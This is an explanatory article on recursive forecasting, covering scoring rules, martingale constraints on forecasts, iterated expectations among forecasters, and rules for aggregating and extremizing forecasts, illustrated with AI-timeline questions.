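# Recursive Forecasting: Forecasts of Forecasts and Their Use on Questions About AI

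## What a forecast of a forecast is and when it is used

A forecast normally predicts an event or quantity in the world, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, who will win an election, or in which year a machine will manage some task. This is a first-order forecast. A second-order forecast predicts another forecast, whether someone else's or the same forecaster's at a later date. Some papers call it a "metaprediction". Recursive forecasting covers methods in which a forecast has another forecast as its target or its input. For example, a forecaster may predict what a panel of experts will say next year or what she herself will say next month, or she may work out one number from the guesses of a thousand other people.

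People who forecast AI have adopted these methods because many of their questions will stay open for decades. Until the answer to a question is known, nobody can score forecasts against it, which makes it hard to pay, rank or trust the forecasters.

### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

Careful forecasters state probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't proven wrong if it doesn't happen, so a single forecast shows very little about how good she is. Over many forecasts, we can check her calibration, which is how closely her probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events she gave a 70% chance should have happened. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* illustrates this with superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. A superforecaster's estimate of 17% is useful because the same person has said 17% hundreds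 of times before, and roughly 17% of those events happened.

Calibration alone is not enough, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore state the goal as sharpness subject to calibration. A sharp forecast concentrates its probability on few outcomes, which for a yes-or-no question means giving probabilities close to 0 or 1.

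The best-known score that responds to both comes from the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "hedging", that is, studying the scoring system instead of the weather and reporting something other than what they believed. The Brier score, in the form most people use today, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a permanent 50% earns 0.25. Brier's own version added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so ran from 0 to 2. In his worked example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time, the best possible constant forecast, would have scored 0.42. (Halve both figures for the modern scale.)

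Brier also published an early calibration check of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. He suggested that they adjust their scale to match, a step now known as recalibration.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better. The two scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens loses one point on the Brier score and an infinite amount on the logarithmic score.

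To see why either score would make a forecaster honest, suppose she believes there is a 70% chance that some AI company will release a new model before the end of the year. The table shows the score she should expect, given that belief, from each of four possible reports. It also includes a third rule, the linear score, which equals the probability she gave to what happened.

| Reported probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Linear score (higher is better) |
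|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic scores she does best by reporting 70%. Under the linear score she does best by claiming certainty, which is why Gneiting and Raftery reject it despite its intuitive appeal. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If she believes p and reports q, her expected score is

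p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which the forecaster cannot change. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at q = p. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. In Gneiting and Raftery's notation, S(P,Q) is the expected reward for reporting P when the forecaster believes Q, and the rule is proper if S(Q,Q) ≥ S(P,Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q, so that any report other than the forecaster's real belief has a lower expected reward.

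The guarantee holds only if the forecaster cares about her expected score rather than, say, her chance of finishing first, her report does not affect the outcome, and somebody observes the outcome. When nobody can observe it, an organiser might score her against another forecast r, called a reference forecast. The same algebra then applies with r in the outcome's place, so her best report is her honest expectation of r. Whether she also has a reason to report her honest belief about the outcome depends on where r comes from.

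All of this is still in use. ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasters, depends on questions that resolve. By July 2026, enough had resolved for the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* to report that the leading models were about as accurate as superforecasters.

### How a forecast can refer to another forecast

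The simplest forecast of a forecast is a prediction of what other people will predict. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to Keynes's 1936 beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. An AI example comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its organisers used reciprocal scoring on long-run questions, rewarding forecasters for how close they came to another group's median forecast (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

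The target can also be a later judge's verdict. In spring 2026 the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of AI specialists and superforecasters, asked panel members how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Settling a question by what a panel says rather than by an observed event is called intersubjective resolution.

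The target may also be the forecaster's own later forecast. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes asking an AI model in August to forecast its September forecast of its October forecast of a November election. In such a self-forecast chain, only the last forecast is compared with the actual result. People do something similar informally when they say they expect to become more worried about AI next year. This is odd because, in theory, a forecast should already include any change the forecaster can foresee.

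Other methods use forecasts as inputs. In June 2026, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, showed a community date of 23 June 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system, computed from the entries of about 1,700 forecasters. This aggregate is a first-order forecast because it predicts when an event will happen, but all its inputs are forecasts. Once forecasters look at the aggregate before making their next entry, it can also influence the forecasts it is computed from.

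The last case is a forecast that affects the event it predicts. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a forecasting system whether their rivals will keep to cautious release schedules. The system predicts that most will speed up, each company decides it cannot risk being slower than the others, and the forecast comes true largely because they read it. A forecaster who knows she has such readers must account for how they will react to her number when she chooses it.

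These cases can combine. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 or 2100. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for the long-run dates, so a forecaster who answered for 2100 was in effect predicting other people's predictions of Bostrom's opinion.

Statisticians also use "recursive forecasting" in a narrower sense, described in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011). A model predicts the next value of a series, then uses that prediction as an input to predict the value after it, and so on. Errors can accumulate along the way. These predictions replace measurements that nobody has taken yet, and the target is always the series itself, whereas in the methods above people or AI models predict, pool or react to stated beliefs.

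### Why questions about AI invite these methods

There is no good reason to use forecasts of forecasts for scoring if the truth will be available in time. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding reports that nobody can verify, and says that scoring against the truth is better whenever possible. Even a small chance of a later check is enough in principle to encourage honesty, because multiplying a proper score by a constant probability of being scored doesn't change which report has the highest expected score.

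The first problem AI questions pose for this arrangement is that they resolve late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to two LEAP survey questions that show the contrast. One asked whether a majority of the panel would ever agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening by 2100 and, if it did happen, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A Brier score for that forecast will not be available soon. The other question asked how long a software task, measured in hours of human expert effort, an AI model could complete with 80% success, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR added a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

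METR-type questions give forecasters feedback to learn from. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere points out that long-range questions allow very few rounds of predicting, checking and improving, and that habits that work on short-range questions may mislead on long-range ones. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for predicting next month but may be bad advice for predicting 2050.

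Some questions have a worse problem than slow resolution, because one of the possible outcomes would make the reward worthless or impossible to pay. If an organiser can pay a forecaster only in worlds where a catastrophe has not happened, her best answer is 0% whatever she believes, since 0% scores perfectly in every world where she gets paid. Lehmann makes this point about company bankruptcy and then about global catastrophes. Sempere applies it to a good outcome: a forecaster who wants prize money should say that AI will not bring unimaginable wealth, because the prize will be worth little if it does. A high forecast of danger may also prompt people to prevent the danger, which leaves no clear way to tell whether the forecast was right. Sempere mentions chained forecasts, such as asking what another group will say in a year's time, as one way around the delay, though they add layers of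 indirection and administrative work.

Forecasts about AI also depend a good deal on how terms are defined. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five sets of criteria for deciding whether "human-level AGI" had arrived. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 50% chance by 2060 to an "advanced AI" that would have to pass four specified tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and an old Atari game. Hadshar reports that in a survey just afterwards, they gave 13% by 2070 to AGI, defined by cheap AI fully substituting for human labour or an equally profound transformation, and 3.8% by 2070 to "transformative AI", defined by a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. These forecasts are old, but the spread is still instructive because much the same people produced all three numbers within a few months.

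Forecasters who don't define what they are predicting leave the argument over what counts until later. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), objects that Benaich did not define the term, and contrasts this with LEAP's two-part definition. Under that definition, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Even this would leave room for dispute, and LEAP's organisers left the decision to a majority of the panel.

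Even a concrete criterion can fail to settle a question. In 2021 Metaculus users began forecasting when the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition, would award its silver medal to an AI. Their median was July 2031. The question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 and has the resolution "Ambiguous", so the forecasts can't be scored.

The remaining difficulty, and probably the deepest, is the shortage of comparable past cases. An election forecaster can start from a reference class, the record of earlier elections, and anyone judging her can check how well she forecast them. No such record exists for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to use substitutes. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several and found that the starting probability of AGI-caused extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in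 6, depending on how he chose and combined them.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions could not settle whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates every rarer risk, some of them enormously. By the formula above, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this worsens the second forecaster's Brier score by an average of about 0.0000003 per forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that one would need around a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better, or a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

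Their figures assume that the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, so most of the noise comes from which questions each one happens to get. If both answer the same questions, the number of questions needed with the Brier score falls to tens of thousands, by a rough calculation. That is still far more than anyone answers in a tournament, so the argument still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that reciprocal scoring solves the problem. They accept that it has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, but argue that it provides no reference class and no test of anyone's skill at forecasting very small probabilities. This seems right for extinction risk. An organiser who scores each forecaster against a panel's median can find out this month who predicted the panel best, but still has no record of how accurately the panel forecasts such events.

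## How forecasts of forecasts should behave in theory

We can check whether a forecast is consistent with other forecasts before we know the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance today and says she will probably give it 60% by Christmas, one of her two statements is wrong. Probability theory tightly limits how one person's forecasts should relate to each other over time, but it allows much more difference between people. Two forecasters who both reason perfectly can each expect the other to give a different number from their own.

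### One forecaster over time

In their lecture notes *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt imagine someone who forecasts Friday's rain on Monday and again on Tuesday. Suppose she says 80% every Monday and 20% every Tuesday. Her Monday and Tuesday forecasts can't both be calibrated, because the first would require rain on 80% of Fridays and the second rain on 20%. After a few weeks she ought to notice the pattern and lower her Monday number. Now suppose she says 50% every Monday, watches the weather report, and moves to 60% in half the weeks and 40% in the other half. If it rains on 60% of Fridays in the first group of weeks and 40% in the second, it rains on 50% overall, and all her forecasts are calibrated. They could not all be calibrated if she said 55% every Monday and made the same Tuesday forecasts.

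The rule behind this is that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, counting each in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. A sequence with this property is a martingale. In symbols, with p for today's probability and p′ for the later one,

E[p′ | what she knows today] = p.

It follows from the law of iterated expectations. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that her probability is simply her expected value of X. Tomorrow she will know more and will have a new expected value of X. Averaging over everything she might learn by then gives back the expected value she has now:

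E[ E[X | tomorrow's information] | today's information ] = E[X | today's information].

A forecaster gives a 20% chance to some AI milestone arriving within five years. Test results are due next month, and she knows that good results would move her to 50% and bad ones to 10%. If q is the chance of good results, then 0.5q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.2, so q must be 25%. If she instead thinks good results have a 40% chance, her forecast today should be 26%.

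Philosophers know a close relative of this rule as the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, write it as

P_now(X | P_t(X) = x) = x.

A forecaster's current probability for X, conditional on her giving X a probability of x at time t, should be x. Averaging over the possible values of x recovers the martingale rule.

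One argument for Reflection is that a forecaster who violates it can be made to lose money. Suppose our forecaster gives an event a 20% probability today, knows that she will give it 30% next month, and will trade at whatever odds she believes. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from her today for 20 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens, then sell it back to her next month for 30 cents. She loses 10 cents whether or not the event happens. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets made at different times that guarantees a loss. As *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* notes, such arguments are especially controversial, partly because they seem to prove too much. A person who expects to forget something can be made to lose money in the same way. Rowbottom and Baumann (2008), in *To Thine Own Self Be Untrue*, describe someone who is certain today that an event won't happen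 and equally certain that she will have forgotten this by morning. She has no reason to adopt tomorrow's opinion. So Reflection applies to forecasters who remember what they learn and revise their probabilities correctly, and Kierland and colleagues restrict their discussion to such people.

The rule also limits how likely a forecast is to rise a long way. Suppose a forecast now at p has a chance c of being at k times p or higher on some later date. Probabilities can't be negative, so the average later forecast is at least c × kp. That average must equal p, so c can be at most 1/k. A forecaster at 20% should therefore give at most a 50% chance to being at 40% or above next year, and at most a 25% chance to being at 80% or above.

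The same limit holds if she asks whether her forecast will ever reach kp. If she freezes the forecast at the first moment it does, the frozen forecast still has an average of p, by Doob's optional sampling theorem, so the chance of ever reaching kp is at most 1/k. For example, if her forecast is 20% today, the chance that it ever reaches 90% is at most about 22%. Pruss (2023), in *Predictability of future credence changes*, uses the theorem to prove that a forecaster who updates in separate steps can never be certain that her probability will at some point be higher than it is now, or that it will at some point be lower.

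The limit on how likely a forecast is to change is much weaker for falls from a low number than for rises, so a low forecast can be very likely to halve but not to double. For example, a fall from 20% to 10% is the same as a rise from 80% to 90% in the probability that the event doesn't happen. That is a rise by a factor of only 1.125, so the chance of this change can be as high as 1/1.125, or about 89%.

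### How much a forecast should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale rule into a test of whether someone changes her mind too much. They measure movement by the squared change in the forecast, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes two lines, both of which use E[p′] = p:

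E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²

p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = E[p′²] − p².

In the test results example, the forecast has a 25% chance of rising by 0.3 and a 75% chance of falling by 0.1, so the expected squared change is 0.0225 + 0.0075 = 0.03. Uncertainty starts at 0.16 and ends at either 0.25 or 0.09, with an expected value of 0.13. The expected drop in uncertainty is therefore also 0.03.

These amounts add up from one update to the next. Once the outcome is known, no uncertainty remains, so the expected total movement between now and then is p(1 − p), however the news arrives. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and a forecast that both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, it goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The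 two cases are equally likely, so the expected total is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

For an AI question at 20% that will resolve in five years, the expected sum of squared changes in the forecast is 0.16. Spread over 60 monthly updates, that is about 0.0027 a month, so the root-mean-square monthly change should be about 5 percentage points. A root mean square gives extra weight to large changes, so if most months bring little news and one or two bring a great deal, the typical monthly change will be well below 5 points.

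A forecast that hardly moves for years is not necessarily mistaken, because the forecaster may be waiting for one decisive piece of news. Too much movement is easier to detect. Augenblick and Rabin show that when a forecast starts at 50%, its expected total movement is at most 0.25, so the total can exceed 5 in at most 5% of cases. A more careful argument lowers that threshold to 2.69, and their numerical work suggests that the true threshold is nearer 1.3. Denain and Steinhardt give a version that can be applied by eye, by counting how often a forecast swings between 20% and 80%. Each swing has at most a one-in-four chance of being followed by another, so ten or more swings should happen less than once in a million.

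Real forecasters come fairly close to the rule but don't meet it. Augenblick and Rabin ran their test on more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, which means that on balance they tended to drift back towards 50%. People who adjusted their forecasts too much on one question were also likely to do so on others. For sporting events on Betfair, a large betting market, price movement nearly equalled the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

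The test is much weaker for forecasts of dates, which are common in AI forecasting. A movement in a probability can be called large because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but an expected year has no such bounds. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster could produce any sequence of expected values, given a suitable set of beliefs about what she might learn. The movement identity has an equivalent for dates, which is that the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance, but using it requires the forecaster's whole distribution over years, not just a single date.

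A further problem is that the martingale rule applies to means, while the forecast date is usually a median. Suppose someone gives 60% to an AI system arriving in 2030 and 40% to 2100, and will learn tomorrow which it is. Her median today is 2030. Tomorrow it will be 2030 with 60% probability and 2100 with 40% probability, which averages to 2058. She therefore expects her median to move 28 years later on average, though she has made no mistake. Her mean today is 2058, and she expects it to be 2058 on average tomorrow.

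### Predictable changes and the choice of when to look

A forecaster can know which way her forecast will probably move and still have no reason to change it now. In the test-results example, there is a 75% chance that her next forecast will be lower than today's. She is right to stay at 20% because the possible rise is three times as large as the possible fall.

Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. If he has a 1% chance of a gaffe each day and 100 days to go, his chance of winning is 36.6%. By tomorrow, there is a 99% chance that it will have risen to 37.0% and a 1% chance that it will have dropped to zero, so its expected value is still 36.6%. Forecasts with deadlines often behave like this. A forecaster's probability that an AI milestone will arrive by 2030 will tend to fall a little in each uneventful month, and jump if the milestone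 arrives.

People who say they will probably be more worried about AI next year may be coherent, as long as they also see a smaller chance of becoming much less worried. They are incoherent if they expect to be more worried on average. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has applied the martingale rule to this case. A long run of small revisions in one direction therefore proves little about a forecaster unless the record covers enough questions to include the rare large jumps.

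The philosopher Alan Hájek devised a puzzle in which you seem certain of the direction your forecast will move. A cable technician will come to your house at some moment after 8 a.m. and before 4 p.m., and you have no idea when. You can bet at even odds on the morning or the afternoon. The chances are equal, so it shouldn't matter which you choose. But some time must pass after 8 a.m. before he comes, and during that time you will have ruled out part of the morning and none of the afternoon. So you are certain that you will at some point think the afternoon more likely. The puzzle is whether this gives you a reason to bet on the afternoon now.

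You shouldn't, and Kierland and colleagues work through the arithmetic. There is a 25% chance that he will have come by 10 a.m., in which case your probability for "morning" will be 100%. There is a 75% chance that he won't have, in which case two of the remaining six hours are in the morning and your probability will be one in three. The average is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 50%, the probability you started with. The same is true of every other clock time.

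The fall looks certain because the argument considers your forecast at "some moment before he arrives". Which moments qualify depends on what has happened, and they exclude all the cases in which your forecast has jumped to 100%. Hájek's answer was that you can't name a time at which you will be sure to prefer the afternoon. Kierland and colleagues think the size of the change matters more than the time. They argue that if you were certain to drop to 40% at some point, you should be at 40% already, even without knowing when the drop would come. But you aren't certain to reach any particular number below 50%. For example, you will fall to 40% only if he hasn't come by 9:20, which has a 5/6 chance of happening. Your forecast for "afternoon" will then have risen from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2, so 5/6 is exactly the maximum chance that the 1/k rule permits.

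Rowbottom and Baumann show in another way that being certain you will change your mind has no bearing on the bet. Suppose you are away all day, and a clock later replays the day backwards from 4 p.m. towards 8 a.m., ringing when it reaches the time he came. You are now certain to favour the morning for a while. It would be absurd to change your bet because someone plans to show you the same evidence in a different order.

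The puzzle also depends on watching continuously. If you check only on the hour, there is a one-in-eight chance that he comes before your first check, in which case your forecast for the morning never dips. Pruss uses this to reconcile the case with his proof about separate updates.

Questions about future forecasts should fix the date in advance, as in "What will your forecast be on 1 October?", so that the martingale rule applies. The rule doesn't apply to "What will your forecast be just before the announcement?" or "What is the lowest your forecast will go?", so a coherent forecaster can give answers to these that differ from her present forecast.

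### Many forecasters with private evidence

Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper beauty contest in which the winner is whoever best matches the other entrants. Each entrant does best to pick the faces they expect the others to pick, rather than those they find prettiest or believe most people find prettiest, because the others are also trying to guess what everyone else will choose. Keynes wrote that players had reached "the third degree", anticipating what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and he suspected that some went further.

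Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, work out what happens at each degree. Suppose a large group of people are forecasting when some AI system will arrive. They all start from the same published evidence, which points to a year m, and each has some private evidence as well: a signal x that equals the true year θ plus an error of her own. The errors are independent and average out to zero across the group. If all the uncertainties follow normal distributions, each person's best forecast is a weighted average,

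(1 − w)m + wx,

where w, between 0 and 1, is larger the more precise her private signal is relative to the shared evidence. Precision here means one divided by the variance, and w is the private precision as a share of the total. Averaging over the group cancels the private errors, so the mean forecast is m + w(θ − m).

Now ask each of them to predict the mean forecast. She knows that it will be m + w(θ − m), but she doesn't know θ. Her best estimate of θ is her own forecast, which she has already pulled part of the way towards m. The formula then pulls it towards m again. Her answer is m + w²(x − m), and the group's average answer is m + w²(θ − m). Each further layer multiplies by another w, so after k layers the average is

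m + wᵏ(θ − m).

Suppose the shared evidence about an AI date points to 2050, the true year is 2035, and w is 0.6. The table gives the group's average answer to each question.

| What each person predicts | Weight left on private evidence | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The date itself | 60% | 2041 |
| The group's mean forecast of the date | 36% | 2044.6 |
| The group's mean forecast of that mean forecast | 21.6% | 2046.8 |
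| The same, five layers deep | 7.8% | 2048.8 |
| The same, ten layers deep | 0.6% | 2049.9 |

Every forecaster in this example reasons correctly. One whose private signal points to 2030 will forecast 2038 and expect the others to average 2042.8. One whose signal points to 2060 will forecast 2056 and expect the others to average 2053.6. Both expect the others' average to be closer to 2050 than their own forecast is, because the shared evidence, which points to 2050, is the only evidence they know the others have. The group's forecasts of itself are too late in this example only because the true year is earlier than 2050. If the true year were 2065, they would be too early by the same amounts.

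Allen and colleagues picture this as a counter that starts on θ. At each layer it stays there with probability w and otherwise moves to m, where it remains. The weight left on the truth is the probability that the counter is still on θ.

When a single forecaster predicts today what she will forecast next month about her forecast the month after, the law of iterated expectations applies at every step, so her answer is the same as her direct forecast, however long the chain. In theory, a self-forecast chain of the kind Arun proposes therefore loses no information if the forecaster is coherent, but a chain that passes from one group of people to another does. Allen and colleagues mainly study a market in which each day's price is the traders' average expectation of the next day's price, and traders buy only to sell the day after. In the simplest version, where nobody learns anything along the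 way, the price five steps before the asset pays out corresponds to the row for five layers in the table, so it lies close to the value implied by what everybody already knew, even though every trader is looking ahead.

Most forecasters who predict other people also care about being right, and the mixed case has a solution too. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin give each player a penalty with two parts, one for distance from the truth, with weight 1 − r, and one for distance from what the others do, with weight r. Each player's best choice is then

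(1 − r) × (her forecast of the truth) + r × (her forecast of the average choice).

The average choice is itself a mixture of the same kind, so her best choice combines every layer of the table, with less weight on deeper layers. With the numbers above, the average answer is still 2041 when r is 0. It rises to 2043.6 when r is 0.5 and to 2048.0 when r is 0.9.

Morris and Shin conclude that people who want to match each other overreact to public information. Any error in the published evidence enters everyone's answer, so averaging over more people doesn't remove it, although it does remove private errors. They also show that better public information can make people's answers less accurate. By their formula, this happens only if people care more about matching each other than about the truth. Even when r is 0.75, the case most favourable to the result, the public information must also be less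 than an eighth as precise as each person's private information. In the AI example it is two-thirds as precise, so a better published forecast would make people's answers more accurate. The overreaction itself occurs whenever r is above zero.

The exact shrinkage by wᵏ depends on the distributions being normal and on everyone having equally good signals. Allen and colleagues note that with other distributions an extra layer can sometimes move the average away from the shared evidence. *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors* (Samet, 1998) proves a much more general result about where the process ends up. Samet imagines asking Eve what return she expects on a share, then asking Adam what he expects Eve's answer to be, then asking Eve what she expects Adam to have said, and so on. A second series starts with Adam. For any finite set of possibilities, each series settles on a number, and both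 Adam and Eve know what that number is. The two series always settle on the same number if and only if Adam and Eve have a common prior, meaning that their opinions differ only because they have seen different evidence. *Notes on Iterated Expectations* (Morris, 2002) identifies that shared number as the expectation based on public information alone.

Forecasters of AI may not have a common prior. Many of them know each other's arguments well and still disagree, which is hard to explain if they differ only in what they have seen. Suppose 60 members of a panel expect some AI system in 2035 and 40 expect it in 2100, everyone knows this, and nobody has private evidence. Samet's two series then never reach the same date. If the first person asked expects 2035, every later answer is also 2035, and if that person expects 2100, every later answer is 2100. Asked to predict the panel's mean forecast,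 all 100 people will correctly answer 2061, though none of them expects the system then. They can do this because they know who is on the panel, and their answers add no information about AI to the panel's own forecasts.

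## Combining forecasts and feeding the result back

The panel in the last example, split 60 to 40 between 2035 and 2100, has a mean forecast of 2061 but a median of 2035. Anyone publishing a single forecast for the panel has to choose one of these or another summary. Many organisers then show the result to the forecasters and let them revise, so each aggregate influences the next.

### Rules for combining forecasts

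Suppose three forecasters give an AI milestone a 1%, 10% and 40% chance of happening this year. The mean is 17% and the median, the middle forecast, is 10%. Under a third common rule, the organiser converts each probability p into log odds,

logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)),

takes the mean of those, and converts the result back into a probability. This gives 8.3%.

On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 0.1% is as large a step as going from 50% to 91%, so the rule is very sensitive to how close to zero the boldest forecaster goes. The last column of the table shows the result if the first forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%. The table also includes a weighted mean, which gives the third forecaster half the weight for having the best track record.

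| Rule | Forecasts of 1%, 10%, 40% | Forecasts of 0.1%, 10%, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.0% | 16.7% |
| Median | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Mean of log odds | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Weighted mean | 22.8% | 22.5% |

The mean has one guarantee, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, take from the older literature on combining models. For any set of forecasts and either outcome,

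squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the mean.

If the milestone doesn't happen, the three forecasters' squared errors average 0.0567 and their squared distances from the mean of 17% average 0.0278. The squared error of the mean is the difference, 0.0289. So unless everyone agrees, the mean gets a better Brier score than the forecasters get on average. It can still do worse than the best forecaster, as it does here, where the one who said 1% scored 0.0001. The identity also doesn't prove that recruiting people who disagree makes a crowd more accurate, a point that Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, credits to the identity's critics. A newcomer with a wild forecast usually raises both the average squared error and the average squared distance from the mean.

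The best rule depends on the crowd. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, compares the two simplest rules, the median and the mean, on human forecasts. In a survey of the general public with about 49 answers per question, the median had a Brier score of 0.145 and the mean 0.159. For superforecasters, the scores were almost equal, at 0.111 and 0.112. Douven found the opposite order among 15 AI models that answered 94 questions without searching the web. The mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. Both are worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so these models were badly overconfident. The mean probably scored better because it stays closer to 50% when the models disagree.

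Weighting forecasts by track record can help if the record is large enough. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took AI forecasts from ForecastBench, fitted weights on half of the data and tested them on the other half. They tested 1,121 pairs of models from 16 overlapping groups, using only models weaker than the best in their group. A plain mean of the two forecasts matched or beat the group's best model for 6% of pairs, and a combination with fitted weights did so for 28%. Larger pools added little. At least one pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 12 for pools of three and 11 for pools of four or five.

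The 28% is a better guide than the 11 out of 16 for someone who has to choose a pair in advance, because Peng and colleagues identified the successful pairs from their test scores. Even the 28% may be a little high, because some questions had several parts and the random split could put parts of the same question in both halves.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

Suppose the public evidence gives an event a 50% chance, and two forecasters each consult a different private source that is right 80% of the time. The sources make their mistakes independently. Each forecaster says either 80% or 20%, and each is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, the mean, the median and the mean of log odds all give 80%. But the first source raises the odds from even to 4 to 1, and the second multiplies them by 4 again, to 16 to 1. The event therefore happens in 94% of such cases,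 so an organiser who publishes 80% understates its chance.

Peng and colleagues credit Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with showing why a weighted mean of calibrated forecasts can need recalibrating. The proof for two forecasters is short. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and let m be the mean of the forecasts p₁ and p₂. Because each forecaster is calibrated, E[p₁X] = E[p₁²] and E[p₂X] = E[p₂²]. Therefore

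E[mX] = ½(E[p₁²] + E[p₂²])

E[m²] = ½(E[p₁²] + E[p₂²]) − ¼E[(p₁ − p₂)²]

E[m(X − m)] = ¼E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

If m were calibrated, the last line would equal zero. It is positive whenever the two forecasters sometimes disagree, which means the event happens more often than m when m is high and less often than m when m is low. The mean is therefore underconfident, and it becomes more so as the forecasters differ more.

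The usual correction is

logit p′ = a + b · logit p,

where p is the aggregate and p′ the corrected forecast. With a at zero and b above 1, every forecast moves away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. In the example, b = 2 gives exactly the right answers: 80% becomes 94%, 20% becomes 6%, and 50% stays where it is. In Platt scaling, the organiser uses the same formula but fits a and b to earlier forecasts and their outcomes. The fitted b can be below 1, in which case the correction makes forecasts less extreme.

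Extremizing does harm when the forecasters share their evidence. If both consulted the same source, 80% is the right answer, and b = 2 turns it into an overconfident 94%, which worsens the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18. Most real groups fall between fully shared and fully independent evidence. An organiser who sees two forecasts of 80% can't tell from the numbers alone whether they rest on one source or two. One way to find out more is to ask forecasters what they expect the others to say, which is the subject of the next section.

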